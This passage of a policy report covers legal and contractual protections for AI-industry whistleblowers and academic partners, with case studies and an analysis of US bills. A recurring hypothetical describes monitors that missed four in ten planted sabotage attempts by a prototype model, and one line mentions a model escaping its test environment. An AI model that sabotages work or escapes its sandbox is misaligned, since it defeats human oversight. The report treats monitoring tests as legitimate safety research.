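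Few workers can pay such bills themselves. Many employment lawyers work for a share of whatever the worker recovers, often a third or more, and charge nothing if she loses, so they choose cases with clear evidence and large losses. A frontier engineer's high pay makes her case attractive, but a lawyer may hesitate if she can sue only under SB 53, which does not expressly provide for damages. Before signing with one, she should ask who pays for expert witnesses and what happens to the fee if she turns down a settlement.

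### Visas

A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. But she must give the Labor Department 180 days to decide a Sarbanes-Oxley claim before she can take it to court. If she can no longer work in the United States, a court may be unable to give her the job back.

The 60 days usually run from the last day for which the company pays her salary, so she can ask it to keep her on the payroll for another two months instead of paying the same amount as a lump sum. An immigration lawyer should check the wording, and she should speak to one before she makes a risky report. California bars employers from threatening to report workers to the immigration authorities in retaliation, but a company can dismiss her without making such a threat.

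### Where to get help

Psst.org, a non-profit that supports technology workers, helps represent Baig. It also runs an encrypted store where workers can deposit information, so that its lawyers can look for other people with the same concern. AIWI helps insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing secrets. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project provide legal help in the United States, and The Signals Network also offers safety and psychological support. In Britain, the charity Protect gives free, confidential legal advice.

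A worker should ask whether she is speaking to a lawyer who is advising her before she describes anything confidential. Conversations with a lawyer for legal advice are normally privileged, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to them. A conversation with a caseworker at a non-profit may have neither protection. The worker can begin with "I work at an AI company, I have a safety concern and I need an employment lawyer", which reveals no secret.

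## How academic partners can hold companies to professional standards

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people against their own employers, so they seldom help a professor when an AI company ends her grant or delays her paper. She depends instead on her research contract and on whether her university will defend it.

Suppose the researcher whose monitors did badly on a prototype persuades her managers to have a university team repeat the tests. Her colleagues will have much less reason to trust the team's findings if the company could have stopped the team from publishing unfavorable results.

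### How companies and universities are tied

A gift to a laboratory creates the fewest obligations. The company normally gets no right to see or delay papers, though the professor knows the company may not give again. Under a sponsored-research contract, the company pays for a particular project and can usually read papers before publication.

Access to data or to an unreleased model can give a company the most control, even when no money is involved, because nobody else can supply it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the social media company X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected from it or pay $42,000 a month.

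A professor with a second appointment at a company may need its permission to publish ideas she considers university work. Her doctoral students have more to lose than she does if the company delays a joint paper, because they need publications to get their first jobs.

Companies also pay outsiders to test their models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as of October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, weeks after both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and redacted only confidential information. A contract Reuters saw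 barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a term can amount to a veto if the company also decides what is confidential.

Readers often cannot tell that a researcher has ties to a technology company. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, written with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49% of the articles had at least one such author, but only 20% included information that revealed a tie. Of the articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules covered. About a third of the academic editors had ties too.

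This definition is broad, since one paper written with a Microsoft employee counts even if the new article is about Facebook. A tie does not show that anyone changed a result, but a company can influence a field without corrupting anybody, by choosing whom to support. Suppose ten laboratories expect monitoring of AI models to work and ten expect it to fail. A company funds the first ten, so each can publish four papers a year while each of the others publishes two. Two thirds of the papers will now come from laboratories that expect monitoring to work, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a finding.

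### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Medicine faced these problems earlier. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and the University of Toronto, was testing the drug deferiprone on young people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. These patients need regular transfusions, which leave dangerous amounts of iron in the body, and deferiprone was meant to remove the iron. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was not controlling iron in some patients and decided to tell them.

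Apotex, which sponsored the trials, disputed her findings, closed the trials and threatened to sue if she went public, according to Times Higher Education. Many accounts say she broke a confidentiality agreement, but the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) disagrees in *Mix Money Medical Research but Don't Ask Us to Take the Medication*. One of her contracts gave Apotex control over the data for a year after the trial ended, but CAUT says no such clause covered the trials in which she found the risk.

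The hospital could have pointed this out, but its executive committee instead publicised Apotex's criticisms of Olivieri's work. Apotex had been discussing a very large donation, and those talks stopped when the dispute began. Olivieri published her results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998. The hospital removed her from her post and later reinstated her.

A review organised by the hospital and university blamed Olivieri for failing to inform the hospital's ethics board. An inquiry commissioned by CAUT took her side in *The Olivieri Report* (2001) and warned that many Canadian institutions still had the same inadequate policies. CAUT had helped to fund her legal battles, so it was not neutral. But Ontario's medical licensing body also cleared her in December 2001, and CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* discusses that decision.

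Regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved deferiprone for some patients, so Apotex had some grounds for its confidence in the drug. But Olivieri had a right to warn her patients even if Apotex turned out to be correct. They were deciding whether to keep taking the drug, and a year's silence would have kept the evidence from them while they decided.

### What the medical editors changed

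In September 2001 the editors of leading medical journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, jointly announced that they would not publish a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Olivieri's dispute was one of several that led up to this rule.

A company could still hide a trial's unfavorable results by never writing them up. In 2004 the editors therefore said they would publish only trials that the researchers had registered publicly in advance. The number of trials on the US government's register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000 between May and October 2005, as the new rule took effect.

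The rule worked because drug companies need articles in respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. An AI company can release a model with a blog post and sell it the same day, so the same rule at AI conferences would put little direct pressure on sales. It might still have some influence through recruitment, because many researchers want to publish and may avoid an employer whose papers the conferences refuse.

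### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

Meta gave its academic partners unusually good terms for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that Meta could not block any result and that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They took no pay and registered their plan before they had the data. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

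Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission", and explained the phrase in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

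Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen, but could not analyse individual users' data on their own computers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

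Meta also influenced which papers came out first. It suggested starting with the experiments, which were the quickest to analyse and in which its own researchers expected the smallest effects. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that some of his claims went beyond the evidence. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers.

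A more serious problem emerged later with a study that compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed, some of them designed to limit false claims of voter fraud. If these changes reduced misinformation in the usual feed, the study would have underestimated how much the algorithm ordinarily spreads.

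The published study did not account for the changes, and five social scientists complained about this in *Science* in September 2024. The original researchers stood by their work and said they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Jackson (2024) notes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, which come from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write.

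Statistical standards can also make a company look better than it should, even if every number is correct, when they are stricter for harms than for benefits. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump. The chance of seeing so large an effect by luck alone was 1.5%. Because they had tested many outcomes, they corrected this figure to 7.6%, which was above the 5% limit in their plan, so they did not count the effect as significant. This was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers had used a 10% limit in a study of Facebook's benefits.

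Apotex tried to silence Olivieri, who had her patients' results. Meta had promised not to silence its academic partners, but they saw only the data it gave them. A university team testing a frontier company's unreleased model could easily face both problems, because the company could try to silence the team and also control what data it sees.

### A contract that protects an unwelcome result

US universities commonly let a sponsor review a paper for 30 to 60 days, with some extra time to file a patent. Many refuse to give a sponsor a veto over publication, partly because of export-control law. Research that a university is free to publish is generally exempt from those controls, but it can lose the exemption if a sponsor may block publication, and foreign students might then need a government licence to work on it. A professor should therefore show a company's draft contract to her university's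 contracts office early, since the office may have stronger reasons than she does to resist a veto.

For the team repeating the monitoring tests, the contract might include:

> We will send the company each paper 30 days before we submit it. Within that time, the company may ask us to remove specific confidential facts it gave us and specific details that would help someone defeat a safeguard. It may not ask us to remove a finding, including how often a safeguard failed. If it needs to file a patent or fix a security flaw, it may extend the 30 days once, to 60. If it does not reply in time, we may publish. An independent reader, chosen by both sides before the work starts and bound by confidentiality, will settle any dispute within 14 days. The company may not otherwise delay or prevent publication. We may say that it asked for deletions and how they affect our conclusions. The company will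 tell us about any change to the model or the monitors during the study. It will keep the tested version and our data available for a year after publication, so that we and other researchers under the same terms can check the work. Every paper will state who paid, who supplied the data and what the company could remove. If we find a serious danger, we may immediately warn the people at risk, our ethics board and any public authority. These rights continue if either side ends the project.

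If the team finishes its paper on March 1, 2027, the dates work out as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The team sends the paper to the company | March 1 |
| The company lists what it wants removed | March 31 |
| The independent reader settles any dispute | April 14 |
| The team can submit if the company needed time for a patent or a security flaw | April 30 |

The team could still submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, whose deadline is usually in May. If the company could hold the paper for six months, the team would have to wait until September, and the company might have released the model by then.

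The company will probably object most to publishing how often its safeguard failed. The contract lets it withhold the list of sabotage attempts that the monitors missed, and it has a good argument for doing so, but its argument for hiding that they missed four in ten is much weaker. OpenAI's terms for the evaluator Apollo Research already separate confidential facts from unfavourable findings in roughly this way. The company might also dispute a sentence revealing that it plans a model that reasons without readable text. The independent reader would then have to decide whether the finding makes sense without that sentence.

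Meta's 63 emergency measures are the reason for the promise to report changes. An AI company could distort a test in the same way, perhaps unintentionally, by updating the monitors halfway through. The right to give an immediate warning is based on Olivieri's case. It matters even in a contract with a short review period, because 30 days is too long to wait if people are already using something dangerous.

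A professor will rarely get every term she asks for. If she has to choose, she should hold out for the right to publish without a veto, because she can disclose most other restrictions in the paper and let readers judge them. If the company insists on a veto, she can still do the work as a paid consultant, but she should not call it independent research.

Data access needs equal care. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta will give four selected laboratories data on teenage users but forbids them to request the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much content close to eating-disorder material as other teenagers did (10.5% of their feeds, against 3.3%). The outside teams will be free to publish all their results, but without access to the content they will not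 be able to detect this pattern.

### Publication review inside the companies

Academic partners often write papers with company employees, and the company can stop those employees from publishing. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They discussed energy use, prejudice in the training data, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding.

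Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how Google treated women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and cited that email. Gebru says Google fired her.

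Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the authors had given reviewers a day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on reducing the harms it described. Gebru's colleagues replied that nearly half of Google's papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Dean's scientific criticism was normal for a reviewer, but authors usually answer such criticism by revising the paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work. That leaves out Google's account and is wrong about the paper, which had not yet been published.

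"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021. Some of the Google authors had taken their names off it, but Google had no power over Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington. A university co-author can protect a paper in this way only if she has a copy of the work and has not signed a contract that gives the company a veto.

Google DeepMind tightened its review of research papers after Google merged it with another research group in 2023. The Financial Times reported the changes in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says managers held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. They also stopped papers on flaws in competitors'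 systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer".

DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers. ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* reports that DeepMind also said it tells other companies about security flaws before publishing them. Giving such notice is standard practice in computer security, and a company has an obvious reason not to publish the methods behind its best model. Neither reason justifies blocking an accurate comparison just because Gemini came second.

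Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economic team, left in September 2025 and moved to METR, an AI evaluator. WIRED later reported that in his farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace.

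OpenAI denied that it was suppressing research and said its economists study disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that releases AI should take responsibility for the results, not only publish on hard subjects. The two aims are compatible, since people outside OpenAI can prepare for lost jobs only if they know about them. Some limits on publishing are reasonable. Miles Brundage, who complained about OpenAI's restrictions when he left in 2024, accepted that a company needs some and had helped to write them.

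*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that AI researchers have engaged more with industry-funded work since 2020, even as its share of papers fell by 14%. Companies can therefore publish less without losing much influence, which weakens any threat to exclude them from conferences.

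### Conference rules on ethics and funding

NeurIPS has a code of ethics and asks specialist reviewers to examine papers that raise concerns. In 2020 it rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The review process probably has a larger effect by leading authors to think about harms, because they know someone may ask about them. But the conference can judge only what people submit, so it can't act when a company stops its staff from writing up a finding.

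NeurIPS also requires authors to disclose who funded their work and any competing interests. They add this only to the final paper, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote it. Readers can therefore see the disclosure, but reviewers cannot consider a company's control when they decide whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS could fix this by asking every author a yes-or-no question, "Could anyone outside the author team have stopped you from publishing?", and showing reviewers the answer without naming the company.

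Disclosure rules also work only if people follow them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that authors in their sample had become more likely to disclose their ties. In their 2025 paper, they suggest that journals prompt authors, reviewers and editors several times to disclose their interests, keep a shared database of those interests, and punish failures to disclose, if necessary by retracting the paper. Retraction seems too harsh for someone who forgot a small grant, but a published correction would be embarrassing enough to make most people check.

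### Boycotts

The clearest success for an academic boycott in AI came in South Korea. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the weapons company Hanwha Systems. In April Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

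KAIST's president made that promise almost at once, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. They had asked for one specific thing, and KAIST depends on foreign colleagues, so it had a lot to lose by refusing. The promise was also easy to make, because KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons. The centre stayed open, and the researchers gained no right to inspect its work, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the boycott changed any research.

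Academics put similar pressure on Google after Gebru left. The conference that published her paper suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, and Luke Stark, a professor in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. Google's chief executive apologised for the distrust her departure had caused, and the company promised to change how it reviews papers and handles such departures. But it did not reinstate her, and the reports about DeepMind suggest that publication review later became stricter.

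A boycott of a frontier company is less likely to succeed than the boycott of KAIST was. The company can do without academic visitors, and partners who refuse its terms may lose the models and computing power they need while rivals accept those terms. A boycott would have the best chance if the laboratories that the company most wants to work with all refused a single term, such as a veto over negative results. The company could then drop that term without abandoning a product.

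### Safe harbours for testing without an invitation

Researchers who want to test a released model without becoming the company's partner can open an ordinary account. But many useful tests involve trying to make the model misbehave, which the terms of service may forbid. The company can then close the account or threaten to sue.

Social media companies have cut off researchers' access and taken them to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data from volunteers about political advertising. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay for lawyers, and a doctoral student threatened with a similar lawsuit may abandon the research.

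*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies for two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to close their accounts for this testing. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. The proposal would take that decision away from companies, because a company is badly placed to judge the motives of someone whose findings embarrass it.

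Companies can fairly object that when someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon, they can't tell whether the person is a researcher or a terrorist. An independent body could address much of this objection by registering researchers and their plans in advance. For the most dangerous subjects, companies could still insist on a supervised test.

US law provides only part of this protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people with hacking for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A test for racial bias also may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems, mostly because it thought the main obstacles lay outside copyright law. The companies have since given more outside testers access, but they choose most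 of these testers themselves.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, so they do not need the company's goodwill to get it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. However, the Act does not give anyone a general right to examine an AI company's unreleased models.

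### Why professional codes have little force in AI

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics that requires members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. The ACM accepts that members may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act, but warns that careless reports can also cause harm. It can expel a member who breaks the code or ban someone from publishing with it, but it cannot stop anyone from working. It does not appear to have publicly disciplined anyone for hiding the dangers of an AI system.

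Just reading the code may not change people's decisions much. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas, and those who had been shown the ACM code made much the same choices as those who had not. The experiment used hypothetical cases, so it is little guide to what happens when an engineer quotes the code to her manager. Quoting it can help her show that her objection is not merely personal.

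Medicine has much stronger sanctions because doctors need a licence to practise. In Olivieri's case, the licensing body investigated and cleared her, and later reprimanded a colleague who had written abusive anonymous letters about her and her supporters. An AI researcher expelled from the ACM could keep working, and most employers would not know or care about the expulsion.

Computer scientists have mostly not wanted licences. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field did not yet know enough for a licence to guarantee safe software. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM's argument applies even more strongly to frontier AI, where experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. A licensing board could hardly punish someone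 for choosing the wrong test under those conditions, but it could punish dishonesty, such as reporting that a safeguard works while hiding the tests it failed.

For academics, the university comes closest to a licensing body. It can refuse to sign a contract that gives the company a veto, discipline a professor who conceals company funding, and pay for her defence if the company sues. In Toronto, the university and its hospital had much of this power, but they were also hoping for a donation from the company involved. A university that wants its professors to trust it should give these decisions to people who do not raise money, and should promise in writing, before any dispute arises, to pay for a professor's legal defence.

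## Writing better protections: choices for lawmakers and companies

A university can protect its professors by changing its own contracts and policies. An AI company could do the same for its staff, but a federal law would protect most staff better. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the several bills before it.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) names Representative Jay Obernolte as the main sponsor of the House version. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate's health and labour committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, is responsible for the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups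 wrote to Cassidy to support it.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports the attempt but does not name an objector or give a reason. The attempt is easily confused with a vote on September 16, when Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he worried that the rule was so broad it could reach search engines and medical software. That objection would not apply to Grassley's bill, which regulates how employers treat people and not how they build products.

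Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to China. It was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. If it doesn't, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats.

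The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. The discussion draft included its own whistleblower protections, but Tech Policy Press calls Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

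The FRONTIER Act could also take away whistleblower rights that staff already have. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that might include the laws' whistleblower sections. By late November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Grassley's bill borrows heavily from older laws in finance and aviation.

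| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Finance | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Mainly employees, including those of many contractors | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Fraud on investors and breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of federal air safety law |
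| Back pay | Double | Single under Sarbanes-Oxley, double under Dodd-Frank | Single |
| Rewards | None | 10–30% of large penalties under Dodd-Frank | None |

### Who should be protected

In their Tech Policy Press article, Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch see three gaps in the bills. The bills leave out people the company does not pay, do nothing to stop companies from imposing gag clauses, and do not mention equity.

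Grassley's U.S. Senate bill leaves out unpaid outsiders because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for her work. METR's staff took no payment when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, so the bill would not have protected them against OpenAI. It might also not protect someone who works at an AI company but is paid by a staffing firm. Tech Policy Press credits the defence amendment with adding contractors, but Grassley's bill already covers independent contractors.

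In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose extending the bill to anyone whose written agreement with a company gives them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. This would cover an evaluator or a university team testing an unreleased model. It would not cover someone who tests a public model through an ordinary account, who would benefit more from the company's promise not to sue them or close their account.

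Whistleblower law in finance shows the risk of defining protected workers too narrowly. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress added subsidiaries to the law in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Congress could avoid similar litigation over AI evaluators by naming them in legislation now.

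A company would still need to be able to end an evaluator's access for careless work or a security lapse, which the contributing-factor test already allows.

### What counts as a danger

Aviation and finance laws mostly protect people who report that someone broke a rule. This works fairly well for aircraft, because regulators have written rules for almost every part and procedure. Nobody has done so for AI models, so a law that protected only reports of violations would miss some of the worst dangers. Grassley's bill therefore also protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

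This test comes from the law that protects federal employees. In a well-known case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court explained that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back the next year.

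The researcher whose monitors missed four in ten planted acts of sabotage on a prototype fears an extremely serious harm. But her colleagues dispute how likely it is, and it cannot happen until the company builds the model. Her measurements make her concern much more specific than a general fear of AI, but a judge could still reasonably decide either way. Lawmakers could help by stating that a danger can be specific even if it depends on a model the company has only planned, provided the employee has evidence about that model or a prototype of it.

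Unlike the law for federal employees, Grassley's bill protects a warning about danger only if the warning concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words, because a company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. The researcher's company, for example, could say that it had promised better monitors before release. She could answer that the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the response was inadequate, but she might have to argue about the quality of the company's safety work before a court considered why she lost her job. Deleting the words would burden honest companies very little.

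The bill separately covers any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, without requiring a violation or a danger to the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's weak defences against spies would probably have qualified, at least if a court accepted that board members work for the company. A model's escape from its test environment on its own would not count, because nobody would have acquired the model, so an employee who warned about it would have to rely on the danger test.

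Grassley's bill also leaves a gap because it covers only federal law. An engineer who reports that his company skipped a test promised in its safety framework is reporting a breach of a state law, California's SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to state laws on AI. The FRONTIER Act would also solve the problem if it made following the framework a federal duty, which is a good reason to pass the two bills together. Grassley's bill also does not protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal or who help a colleague make a report. Gitau and colleagues propose amendments to cover both.

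### Who may hear the warning

Grassley's bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with the power to investigate or act.

This generous list includes no agency that is clearly responsible for dangerous AI models. An employee could send her results to an official who has never heard of planted sabotage and has no power over the company. Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office, which would receive and investigate reports from the whole industry. It could also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

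Sending a warning that contains company secrets to a member of Congress is riskier than sending it to a federal agency. Federal employees commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority, but the Constitution protects a senator who reads one aloud on the Senate floor. The bill could still let people take warnings to Congress but require them to send detailed technical material to an agency or a committee that can store it securely.

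None of this protects an employee who goes to the press. Federal employees have more freedom, and the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean shows why that can matter. In 2003, soon after the government had warned of a hijacking plot, MacLean learned that it planned to take marshals off certain long flights to save on hotel costs. His superiors would not reconsider, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the government reversed the decision within a day. It later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the whistleblower law could protect him, because no statute had specifically prohibited the disclosure.

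Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal resembles the EU's rules and the last principle in the Right to Warn letter. Companies would object that an employee decides for herself whether other reports have failed, and cannot take the information back if she is wrong.

A compromise could protect a public warning that leaves out details that would help someone copy a model or defeat its safeguards. An agency would first have 90 days to act, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The researcher could then publish her failure rate but not the list of sabotage her monitors missed. MacLean's warning would have qualified as urgent. Companies would lose some secrecy about their plans, but only after an agency had a chance to respond to the warning.

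### Contracts that deter people from speaking

Under Grassley's bill, workers cannot sign away its protections or be forced into arbitration first. This helps someone the company has already punished, but it does much less for an employee who has read a frightening confidentiality agreement and is wondering whether to call a regulator. Tech Policy Press cites a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that sweeping agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

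The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers relied on in 2024, fills this gap in finance by letting the agency punish a company for imposing the clause, even if nobody has tried to speak. The SEC brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan's brokerage over agreements with its clients.

An AI bill could copy the rule in one sentence: "No person may impede, by contract or otherwise, a report that this Act protects." The bill would also need to name an agency to enforce this ban, because an employee has little reason to sue over a clause that nobody has used against her. Companies could comply cheaply by adding an exception to their standard contracts and writing to everyone who signed an old one.

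### Remedies, and what double back pay leaves out

An employee who wins under Grassley's bill gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She needs to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her, which is the same standard as in aviation law.

The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days for a decision. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days after the retaliation to file. A court might apply the same limit to AI workers, so Congress should write a longer deadline into the bill.

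The bill does not define back pay, so the largest uncertainty is how to treat equity. Suppose the researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and received $1.2 million of shares when she joined, vesting evenly over four years. The company dismisses her in retaliation after one year, so she loses unvested shares that were worth $900,000 when she joined. Six months later she finds a job that pays $200,000 with no equity. She wins her case two years after the dismissal but does not return to her old job. By then the shares have tripled in value. OpenAI's valuation rose by more than that between late 2024 and 2026.

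She has lost $150,000 in salary during six months without work and another $150,000 over 18 months at lower pay. Her unvested shares would now be worth $2.7 million, so her total loss is $3 million. The award, before interest and legal costs, depends on how the court treats the shares.

| What the court does | Award | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles her lost salary and ignores the shares | $600,000 | 20% |
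| Doubles her salary and the shares that would have vested by then, at their original price | $1.8 million | 60% |
| Doubles her salary and the shares that would have vested by then, at their current price | $4.2 million | 140% |
| Doubles her salary and adds all the unvested shares once, at their current price | $3.3 million | 110% |

An award of $600,000 is little more than a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. A company that badly wanted to get rid of a critic might be willing to pay that much.

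Tech Policy Press suggests a sentence that would make taking back equity unlawful retaliation. That would protect shares the employee already owns, but it would not tell a court how to value the ones she never received. Congress should also require companies to pay double the lost salary but restore lost shares only once, at their current value. Doubling the shares too would make the punishment depend on how much the company's share price had changed since the dismissal.

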